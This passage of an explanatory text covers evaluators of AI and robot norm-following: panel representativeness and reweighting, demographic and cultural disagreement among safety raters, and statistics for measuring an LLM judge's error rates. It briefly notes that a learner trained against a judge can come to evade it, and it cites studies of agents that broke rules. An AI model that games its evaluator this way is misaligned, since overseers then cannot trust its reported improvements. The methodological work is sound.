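Suppose the care robot's company supplies robots to many homes, and the robots tidy residents' bedside tables while the residents are out. Half of all residents need daily nursing, and 30% of this group call the tidying wrong. The other half live more independently, and 80% of them call it wrong, so 55% of the whole community object. The company's evaluator is a panel of 100 people, 80 of whom are nursing residents because they are easier to recruit. This panel permits the tidying by 60 votes to 40. Measured against the community's majority, the panel misses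 every violation of this kind, so m is 100%, although no panel member has made a mistake.

### Reweighting and its limits

The usual correction is to weight each person's verdict by their group's share of the community divided by its share of the panel. Nursing residents get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and independent residents get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| | Share of community | Panel members | Members who object | Weight | Weighted objections |
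|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing residents | 50% | 80 | 24 | 0.625 | 15 |
| Independent residents | 50% | 20 | 16 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 40 | | 55 |

The weighted panel gives the right answer, 55%. But because the result depends so heavily on 20 people, it is only about as precise as one from an evenly split panel of 70.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the panel. If the panel had no independent residents, the company would find that 30% of members objected, and it couldn't tell from the verdicts that half the community was left out.

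Reweighting also assumes that the panel members from a group resemble the rest of that group. Suppose the company recruited its 20 independent residents at residents' meetings. Half of all independent residents attend these meetings, and 80% of them object to the tidying, but only 40% of those who never attend do. Overall, 60% of independent residents and 45% of the whole community object, so most people permit the tidying, as the unweighted panel correctly found before reweighting reversed its verdict.

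### Who labels AI behaviour

Most labelling tasks use three to five people per item. Even if a company draws five people at random from a community in which 55% object, the panel's majority will permit the act about 41% of the time. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided this problem by having 123 Americans, balanced as far as possible by age and ethnicity, all judge the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing careless raters left 104 verdicts on each conversation.

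A safety expert had also labelled each conversation. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them, usually because the expert was stricter. Only the expert judged 30% of the conversations unsafe, while only the crowd judged 4% unsafe. Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels would apply noticeably different norms. The figures don't show whether the crowd overlooked real dangers or the expert applied company guidelines that most people don't share.

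Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) showed in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that a panel's makeup affects how well its choices suit other people. They had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They then simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. In the American data, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than a mixed panel's choices did. Panels of 100 White people tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher than a representative panel's choices, but that non-White people rated lower. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when shown with three others. These ratings measure what people like in a chatbot, not what they would forbid it to do.

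For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with the requests that produced them. They scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the probability that someone from the first group named gave a higher score than someone from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

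| | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters compared with White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z compared with Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are small, but they can change a verdict when opinion is nearly even. In simulations of five-rater panels, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images about bias that panels of everyone else would usually pass. Two automatic classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters caught. The researchers had chosen images on which the policy-trained raters disagreed, so ordinary images would probably produce fewer reversals.

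Outsiders sometimes find a remark more harmful than the people it is about do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity scores than the groups themselves did to content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, but lower scores than Asian raters did to content about Asian people.

### Small differences between groups, large ones within them

Evaluators' judgments vary with their country as well as their age, gender and ethnicity. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' countries and their demographics. They grouped countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural group helped predict their verdicts even after the researchers controlled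 for demographics.

They also counted the items that raters from exactly one of four broad cultural regions would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of most of the datasets, including 485 of the 4,453 items in the largest. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, which all five raters from more traditional countries found offensive and none of the eight from more secular countries did. A panel without raters from traditional countries would have passed it. The 10% figure is rough because a region needed only three raters to count, and it fell to about 3% under a stricter test.

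Yet cultural group accounted for only about 5% of the variation between individual raters, and demographics accounted for about the same. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, found a similar pattern when 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI. More educated, male and liberal raters gave somewhat lower scores, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But the raters' traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while the content of the requests explained 27.3%. Much of the disagreement is therefore between people within the same groups that a company would use for reweighting, and changing the groups' weights can't correct for it.

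Evaluators' politics can affect their judgments more on particular subjects. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), ideology was the labeller trait most closely linked to whether they called an American election post speculative. The association was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), compared with at most 0.13 for education. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested whether liberals and conservatives would both approve of a balanced answer. Compared with a one-sided answer, balance lowered approval only slightly on average, but it lowered conservatives' approval by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval by 14% on defunding the police.

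Some apparent differences between groups are only differences in how a researcher describes them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred a set of rules for each demographic group from the DICES verdicts. Groups often had unique rules, but many of these led to the same verdicts that other groups reached by different rules. Comparing two groups' verdicts on the same acts is therefore a better test of whether their norms differ than comparing their reasons.

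### Whose judgements language models reproduce

If a company replaces its panel of evaluators with a language model, the model's judgments still reflect those of the people who labelled its training data. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), for example, trained separate models on Republicans', Democrats' and independents' labels of comments about LGBTQ+ news. The models disagreed with each other less than the labellers had, but the political differences were still visible.

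Most judges come without a record of whose verdicts they learned. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. For each text, the study measured how closely a model's spread of likely answers matched the spread of ratings within each demographic group, from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for a perfect match. When not told whom to represent, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average match was 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters. There was almost no gap between men and women.

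Telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person worsened their match with Black raters on offensiveness by 0.074. The table compares how far each group's average rating differed from the overall average with how far the models' ratings moved when they were told to answer as a member of that group. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference in offensiveness rating | Change in the models' rating |
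|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and showed one for women that did not exist, which looks more like stereotyping than adopting a group's view. The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, but the larger ones tested were no better at adopting a group's view.

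Rastogi and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since adding demographics to the instructions raised a small model's correlation with human raters from about 0.02 to 0.23. But the correlation rose by a similar amount for every group, so the model may have become better at the task without learning anything about how the groups differ. Saakyan and colleagues also advise against using models in place of raters from different cultures. On their largest dataset, none of four models reliably did better than calling everything unsafe. The models were more useful for finding items that cultures were likely to disagree on, which a company could then send to people.

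*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found the same kind of tilt in judgements of what is reasonable, a standard courts often use. On single questions the models seldom matched one group clearly better than another, but small differences in the same direction added up over 25 questions. A company that checked its judge on only a few acts could easily miss it.

### What to do with disagreement

Someone has to combine the evaluators' verdicts into a signal for the learner. Taking the majority is the simplest method, but it discards the most information. If 55% of residents object to a robot tidying and 95% object to it reading their letters, a majority vote labels both acts "violation", and the robot has no reason to treat them differently. If it received the percentages, it could leave letters alone and ask before tidying.

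The percentages still don't show who objects, but the company can find out by modelling each labeller separately. *PluriHarms* gave GPT-5 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for 50 more. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.195, compared with 0.256 when it was given the panel's average scores instead. Modelling each person nearly solves the problem of the bedside tables, because the robot can tidy for those who like it and leave the others' tables alone. It doesn't settle whether anyone may cross in front of the television, because the same answer has to apply to everybody in the room.

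*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) separates predicting what people think from deciding whose views count. Its system models every labeller in a dataset. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women from particular groups, and the system repeatedly draws labellers who fit, predicts their votes and combines them. The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset implied, and using these juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels.

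A jury makes it clear whose judgments count, but someone still has to choose the jurors. A manager who wants bedroom doors open could fill the jury with night staff. Unlike real jurors, the predicted ones also can't change their minds after hearing an argument.

### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Majority judgments can also contradict each other. Suppose the robot enters a bedroom shortly after knocking. Under the home's norm, this is a violation only if the robot waited too briefly and had no good reason to hurry. Three residents judge what happened.

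| | Waited too briefly? | No good reason to hurry? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident is consistent, but a majority thinks each criterion for a violation is met, and a majority also thinks there was no violation. The same opinions will therefore lead a company to penalise the robot if it combines votes on each criterion, but not if it asks residents for overall verdicts.

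The contradiction can run the other way when any one fault is enough for an unsafe verdict. In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's overall verdict as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions. If three raters each object on different grounds, all three find the conversation unsafe, yet on each question at least two of them find nothing wrong. A learner that receives both kinds of label might treat the apparent contradiction as random error. The company can avoid that by choosing one method in advance and telling the learner's trainers which it used.

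### Norms that people enforce but don't hold

A robot that learns from frowns and remarks sees only what people enforce, which can differ from what they really think even when nobody is acting on a grudge or rivalry. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people sometimes enforce norms they privately oppose to show that they comply out of conviction rather than under pressure. In two of their experiments, a wine tasting and an evaluation of an academic text, participants who had gone along with the group under pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter.

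Suppose only 4 of 30 residents mind when someone crosses in front of the quiz. Another 20 don't mind but click their tongues anyway to avoid seeming indifferent to the quiz. The robot counts 24 residents as objecting and concludes that the norm is popular, although an anonymous survey would find only 4 who object.

In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated how such a norm can spread through a population in which a few fanatics support it and the great majority oppose it. The norm never took over when every agent could observe every other, but it could take hold in one place and spread from there when agents saw only their immediate neighbours. Surprisingly, adding more fanatics made this less likely, as did adding links between distant agents. A robot that learns from one corridor could therefore mistake local pressure for the opinion of the whole home.

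Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that audiences often suspect enforcers of hiding something. If complaining makes people look suspicious, those who sincerely hold a norm may keep quiet. The robot would then make the opposite error, because it would see too little enforcement of a norm that people do hold.

One way to detect either problem is to ask people privately what they think and what they expect others to think, much as Rastogi and colleagues did. On average, their raters judged images less harmful to themselves than to others. In a home, the same gap might mean that residents enforce, for one another's sake, a norm that few of them want. Residents may also be correct that something would upset others more than it upsets them.

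The robot still has a reason to avoid crossing the screen, because 24 people will object if it does. But if it also reports visitors who cross, the norm will appear to have one more supporter, though only four residents hold it.

### When a good panel goes out of date

A panel that matches its community this year may not match it next year. Suppose 55% of residents object to the tidying, a third of all residents are replaced during the year, and only 30% of the newcomers object. The share who object falls to about 47%, so most residents now permit the tidying, though nobody has changed their mind. A classifier trained on the old panel's judgments will keep penalising the tidying.

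The company can reweight the old verdicts if it knows who has moved in and the old panel included some people like them. But reweighting can't account for the same people changing their minds. Jury learning has the same limit. Gordon and colleagues point out that a user can choose different jurors as culture shifts, but the jurors' opinions still date from when the researchers collected the labels. Kirk and colleagues collected all the PRISM ratings within one month at the end of 2023, so a model trained on them learns what people thought of chatbots then.

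The company can repeat some questions less often than others. If objections fall by 5 percentage points a year, an act that 55% object to will reach an even split after one year, while one that 95% object to will take nine years. The company should therefore check contested acts first, which is another reason to keep the percentages as well as the majority's verdict.

### Is representativeness the right aim?

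There is a strong case for evaluators who match the community, because its members have to live with what the learner does and know things about their customs that outsiders don't. Kirk and colleagues also treat taking part in decisions about AI as a matter of justice in itself. If a company overrides residents' judgments about tea rounds because it considers its own better, it is no longer learning the residents' norms.

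However, the people an act affects may deserve more weight than their share of the population. If 26 of the 30 residents think it's fine for the robot to read out the other four residents' medicines in the lounge, a representative panel will permit it. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black people a central place on juries about online abuse because they are often its targets. Kirk and colleagues also ask whether there are limits to what counts as legitimate feedback, since people can prefer things that harm themselves or others.

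Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, objects to relying on the community for basic moral norms. He argues that a system that learns only from data holds true moral beliefs only if it is lucky enough to have good data, and that with bad data it would believe the opposite just as readily. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating abuse within a day. Using a perfectly representative panel of those users would not have prevented this.

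Olson's remedy is to give the learner a few moral principles, such as one against harming others, that it uses to check what it learns. The learner then distinguishes what a population thinks people should do from what people should do. A hateful message is evidence only of what the population thinks. Conventions such as wearing a suit to a meeting are not based on such principles.

He also proposes a test in which researchers train a system on normal verdicts, then on reversed ones, and ask it the same questions after each round. A good system should change its answers about conventions and keep its answers about morality. If the home reverses the order in which it serves tea, the care robot should start serving the newest resident first, but it should not start withholding an unpopular resident's medicine because the others approve.

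But somebody has to choose the principles and decide which norms are mere conventions. Olson himself raises the objection that this gives the people who write the principles a higher status than the people from whom the system learns. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on any one society, though he accepts that the problem remains. An abstract principle such as "don't harm others" is also useful only with a view of what counts as harm, and the raters in DICES, *PluriHarms* and *Whose View of Safety?* disagreed about that. And if no later evidence can override a principle, nobody can correct it by giving the learner better verdicts.

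These objections are weaker against a few narrow limits than against a full moral code. In *PluriHarms*, people disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harm, and less about the extremes. Limits on extreme acts, such as locking a resident in or withholding medicine, would therefore overrule few people. Neither the company nor the home's majority should set these limits alone, because the company has its own interests and the limits exist partly to protect residents from that majority. A public body that has to give reasons and hear appeals would be a better choice, although its membership would matter too. The residents can decide matters within those limits, such as the tea.

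## How can an evaluator's error rates be measured?

Researchers can measure an evaluator's error rates by comparing its verdicts with more reliable ones on a sample of acts. The main difficulty is finding enough violations. When most acts comply with the norm, even a large random sample contains few violations, so researchers learn little about how often the evaluator misses them.

Suppose the care robot company's robots entered bedrooms 10,000 times last month, and 200 of those entries (2%) broke the norm. The company's new judge for bedroom entries misses 10% of violations (m = 0.10) and wrongly flags 5% of compliant entries (f = 0.05). The company doesn't know any of these rates and has to estimate them.

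### The norm, the acts and the reference

The company first writes down the norm. "Knock and wait for an answer" doesn't specify how long the robot should wait if nobody answers, or whether it may go straight in after hearing a fall. If the judge and the people checking it read the norm differently, the company will count the difference as the judge's error. The company also has to decide which acts the results should apply to. A study of daytime entries doesn't measure error rates at night, when more residents are asleep and can't answer.

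Measuring the error rates then requires a *reference standard*, the best available verdicts on the same entries. The judge has only the log, so the reviewers should also have other evidence, such as corridor video and the resident's own account from that day. They should reach their verdicts before seeing the judge's, and they should be able to answer "can't tell". The previous section discusses who the reviewers should be.

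Even a few mistakes by the reviewers can badly distort the estimate of m. Suppose they miss 5% of the 200 violations and wrongly mark 1% of the 9,800 compliant entries as violations. They would record 288 violations, 190 real and 98 false. A perfect judge would pass the 98 false ones, so it would appear to miss 34% of violations. The company can avoid most of this error by having other reviewers re-examine only the 288 entries marked as violations, out of 10,000.

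### Why accuracy misleads

With a perfect reference for all 10,000 entries, the company would get this table.

| | Judge: violation | Judge: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a violation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Really compliant | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 9,490 entries, so its accuracy is 94.9%, but a judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Only 180 of the 670 flagged entries, or 27%, are violations.

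*Cohen's kappa* tries to fix this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 6.7% of entries and 2% are violations, so p_e = 0.067 × 0.02 + 0.933 × 0.98 = 0.9157. Kappa is therefore (0.949 − 0.9157)/(1 − 0.9157), or about 0.40, which many researchers would call mediocre.

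But kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. If the company tested the same judge on a set where half the entries were violations, kappa would be 0.85, and 95% of the flagged entries would be violations instead of 27%. The rates m and f would be the same in both tests, as long as the two sets contained similar kinds of violations. A study should therefore report m, f and the base rate separately.

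### Finding enough violations

A random sample of 1,000 entries would contain about 20 violations, and the judge would miss about two of them. The estimate of m would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%. The estimate of f would be much more precise, with an interval from 3.8% to 6.5%, because it would use 980 compliant entries.

A judge that misses no violations in a test may still miss some in use. A judge with missed-violation rate m catches all of n violations with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For n = 300 and m = 1%, this is about 5%, so if a judge catches all 300, we can say with 95% confidence that m is at most about 1%. A common shortcut for this upper limit is 3/n. At a base rate of 2%, the company would need to review about 15,000 random entries to find 300 violations, and it has only 10,000.

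*Enriched sampling* means reviewing a larger share of the entries that are likely to be violations. The company might review half of the flagged entries and a tenth of the others, then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. The table shows the expected results.

| | Entries | Reviewed | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 670 | 335 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
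| Not flagged | 9,330 | 933 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

With the weights, the company correctly finds that the judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant entries. Without them, the judge would seem to miss only 2% of violations (2 of 92) and wrongly flag 21% of compliant entries (245 of 1,176).

This design measures f very precisely, but the estimate of m still depends on the two violations found among the unflagged entries, and by chance there could easily have been none or four. The interval for m runs from about 1% to 29%, which is hardly narrower than with the random sample.

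To measure m, the company needs a way to find suspicious entries that doesn't rely on the judge. It could review every entry that led to a complaint or in which a sensor shows the door opening within a second of the robot's arrival, plus a random sample of the rest. It could also stage 300 violations in an empty room and count how many the judge catches. Staging is quick, but it measures m only for the kinds of violation that somebody thought to stage.

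The usual interval formulas also assume that the entries are independent. If a robot visits the same resident ten times and the judge mishears her every time, the ten errors carry little more information than one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a paper were similar. To account for this dependence, it calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. The care company could likewise resample whole homes.

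### Where the errors fall

Overall error rates can hide a serious fault, as the averages in earlier sections did. The judge's 20 misses and 490 false accusations might divide like this.

| | Entries | Judge's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations: no knock | 170 | 3 | m = 1.8% |
| Violations: knocks but doesn't wait | 30 | 17 | m = 57% |
| Compliant: residents with quiet voices | 1,400 | 280 | f = 20% |
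| Compliant: other residents | 8,400 | 210 | f = 2.5% |

This judge rarely misses a case where the robot enters without knocking, but it passes most cases where the robot knocks and walks in. It also flags many proper visits to residents whose answers the microphone doesn't pick up. A robot trained on its verdicts could learn to visit those residents less.

Breaking the results down makes each estimate less precise. The 57% is based on 30 violations and has an interval from 39% to 73%, which is still enough to show a problem. With only three such violations, the company could learn almost nothing about how the evaluator handles them. The company should therefore choose the kinds and groups that matter before it samples, and look for enough examples of each. Choosing them afterwards also makes chance findings more likely, because with 40 subgroups a couple will look unusual by luck alone.

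### Working back to the real rate of violations

Once the company knows m and f, it can estimate how often its robots break the norm from the judge's verdicts alone. If the real share of violations is π, the judge flags a share

p = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.

Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for π in 1978, for medical screening tests:

π = (p − f)/(1 − m − f).

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language-model judges and gives a formula for its uncertainty. The method treats the human verdicts as true, so any errors by the reviewers carry over into the result.

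When violations are rare, the correction is very sensitive to f. If the company estimated f as 6% instead of 5%, it would conclude that only 0.8% of entries were violations. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating m and f from 300 violations and 300 compliant entries would give a violation rate of 2%, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, which doesn't rule out zero. Using 3,000 compliant entries instead would reduce the margin to 1.1 points.

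The best mix of labels therefore depends on whether the goal is to measure m, which takes violations, or to estimate π, which takes mostly compliant entries. In this example, Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb gives about ten compliant entries per violation, while their full formula gives about 36 with the true base rate. They differ because the rule of thumb assumes that the judge flags roughly the right share of entries.

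Reviewers could also skip the judge and label a random sample. With 3,300 random entries, the margin of error would be about 0.5 percentage points, less than half the correction's margin with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when each approach is more precise. A judge that is right 95% of the time about both violations and compliant acts beats direct labelling only if the base rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough to beat direct labelling.

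The correction is more useful when the company can reuse one set of labels for months. If violations rose to 8%, the judge would flag 11.8% of entries, and the formula would return 8%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the base rate changes, while several alternatives become biased.

The correction requires m and f to stay the same, and training a robot against the judge can raise m, as an earlier section showed. Suppose m rises to 80% while 2% of entries are still violations. The judge would flag 5.3% of entries. Correcting this figure with the old error rates would give an estimate of 0.4%, and the company would announce a large improvement that hadn't happened.

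Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example of a judge whose error rates differ between the systems it judges. On biology questions with known answers, the language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates widened this deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model produced an interval more than 100 points wide.

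A method called PPI++ came closer. It starts from human verdicts on a random sample and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky draw:

estimate = (violations in the sample) + λ × (flagged overall − flagged in the sample),

where all three quantities are shares and λ depends on how informative the judge is. Suppose reviewers find violations in 2.6% of 1,000 random bedroom entries, and the judge flags 7.3% of the same entries but 6.7% of all entries. The sample probably contains slightly too many violations. With λ at its best value here, about 0.27, the estimate falls to 2.4%. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and a useless judge does no harm. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the true 4.8 lay just outside the interval.

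Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and J for each system compared, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. The care company should do the same when it compares a robot before and after training.

None of these formulas can correct the results of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of AI agents that carry out transactions over many turns of conversation. One judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no violations at all. The paper concludes that a report of no violations puts no limit on the true rate unless people also label some of the conversations. It also warns against combining different units, since the one-fifth figure is a share of failure patterns and the correction needs the share of individual turns.

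### When nobody has the right answers

If no verdicts are clearly better than the rest, the company can compare several fallible evaluators, though their agreement is evidence of reliability rather than validity.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate each rater's error rates without a reference standard. Their method treats the true status of each act as an unknown, called a *latent class*, and assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. The calculation can start by treating the majority verdict on each act as true. It then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

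1. Estimate the base rate and each rater's m and f from the current guesses about the acts.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each act is a violation, giving more weight to the better raters.

The method normally needs at least three raters. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the shares of the eight combinations provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the base rate and two error rates for each rater. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns. The method must also assume that the raters do better than chance, because otherwise it could swap "violation" and "compliant" and fit the data equally well.

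The method gives wrong estimates when judges share errors, and its results may still look normal. Suppose three judges review the 10,000 entries. All three pass the 80 violations in which the robot knocked first, and each independently misses 10% of the other 120. The method would class the 80 as compliant and report a base rate of about 1.2% and an m of about 10% for each judge. The true base rate is 2%, and each judge misses 92 of the 200 violations, or 46%.

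Language models do share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong about 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. About half of the unanimous mistakes involved seeing a contradiction where there was none. Dawid and Skene's method would have treated the nine judges' agreement on those items as near proof that they were right.

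Independence is a more plausible assumption when the evaluators work from different evidence, as a model reading the log, a sensor on the door and the resident herself would. Reviewers can also examine a random sample of the entries on which all the evaluators agreed, since a mistake that every evaluator made can only be among those entries.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Some acts have no single correct verdict. If the robot waits four seconds and enters, six of ten reviewers might call it compliant and four might call it a violation. The votes would be the same whether the reviewers firmly disagreed or all ten thought either verdict was reasonable and picked one because the form required it.

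In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that such forced choices can't distinguish these cases, even if reviewers never make mistakes. They recommend letting reviewers mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or adding a "could be either" option. In their simulations, one rating per item with the extra option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

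They also show how much this can matter, using a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the rating options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knew how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried different assumptions about this number and, for each, calculated how often a judge's decision to allow or block a comment matched the decision implied by the human ratings.

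| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual test, agreement with the most common human rating, selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge under every assumption. That choice was wrong if at least 30% of those raters would also have accepted "toxic". The models are old, but the problem comes from the rating form and would affect newer ones too.

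For the care robot, the company could calculate m and f only from entries on which most reviewers accept a single verdict. It could then report how often the judge gives a firm verdict on the remaining entries, where a penalty would teach the robot a rule that the residents don't have.

### How two recent studies checked their judges

In NormGym, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to score from 1 to 7 how well each newcomer's stated belief matched the true norm. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70,000 beliefs from seven models. The joint success rates don't depend on these scores.

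To check the judge's scores, 30 people each reviewed ten beliefs. For each belief, they saw the true norm and the judge's score and reasons, then rated how far they agreed with the judge on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4, "agree". Of the 300 ratings, 70% were "agree" or "strongly agree", 17% were neutral and 14% expressed disagreement.

This suggests that the scores were mostly reasonable, but it doesn't provide an error rate. People who have just read a plausible justification are more likely to accept the score, and someone who would have given a 4 might still "agree" with a 5. The check might therefore miss a judge that was consistently a point too generous. The ratings also don't show whether the wrong scores were mostly too high or too low, or whether errors were more common for some families of norms. Asking people to score the beliefs on the same scale without seeing the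 judge's answer would have measured all of this with the same number of judgements (300).

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test. Li and colleagues also had it sort the rules in each model's final beliefs, and it classed 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious. It classed a larger share of its own rules as correct or partly correct. Those labels may well be accurate, but self-preference could produce the same result, and a check that pools all the models can't distinguish between these explanations.

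Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5-mini to judge which agents had really broken the rules. They compared its verdicts with those of a costlier model, GPT-5.4, run through the transcript-analysis tool Docent. The verdicts matched for 81–89% of agents. The researchers published the full counts, so readers can also calculate the other measures, treating GPT-5.4's verdicts as correct.

| Environment | Agents | Agreement | m | f | J | Kappa |
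|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 896 | 88.8% | 24% | 3% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot | 887 | 80.8% | 20% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fishery | 480 | 81.5% | 24% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

GPT-5-mini's agreement with the costlier model is almost the same in the chatbot contest and the fishery, but it wrongly flagged three times as large a share of compliant agents in the chatbot contest. It flagged fewer agents than the costlier model in all three environments, so Ye and Steinhardt call their violation rates conservative, which is correct if the costlier model's judgments are right.

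The rates in the table apply to agents rather than acts. An agent counted as a violator if GPT-5-mini flagged it in any of up to 15 rounds. An agent that broke the rules five times needed to be caught only once, so the model may miss a larger share of individual violations than the table suggests. The false accusation rate, however, is lower per round than per agent. If errors in different rounds were independent, a rate of 18% per agent over 15 rounds would mean only about 1.3% per round. Anyone using GPT-5-mini to penalise single acts would have to measure its error rates per act.

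The comparison also leaves out Qwen3-0.6B, the much smaller model that checked reports during the simulations.

The more expensive model is also a language model from the same company as GPT-5-mini. The researchers inspected its results by hand to refine its instructions, but the published counts compare only the two models, so violations that both miss aren't counted as errors. Both models passed 954 of the agents. If people read the transcripts of 300 of these agents, chosen at random, and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 954 were violators.

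## Does an accurate evaluator make a good teacher?

An accurate evaluator can be a poor teacher. A test set shows whether the evaluator judges a fixed collection of acts correctly, but during training it has to judge whatever the learner does, which keeps changing. It also has to score the learner's better acts clearly higher than the worse ones, or its scores will give the learner little guidance on how to improve.

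A judge might score the care robot's bedroom visits from −1 to 1, giving 0.02 for knocking and waiting, 0.01 for knocking and walking in, 0 for not knocking, and −1 for breaking down the door. It ranks these outcomes correctly. But the robot never breaks down doors, so all its visits score between 0 and 0.02, and training on these scores barely changes its behavior. A cruder judge gives 1 for any visit with a knock and 0 for the rest. Training on its scores will soon teach the robot to knock, though not to wait.

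### Accuracy and separation

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of people. Accuracy, in their definition, is the share of pairs of answers that the reward model puts in the right order. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores are for answers that the learner is likely to give:

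Var(r) = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the learner, r is the score, and E is the average over such draws. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so the two quantities can differ freely.

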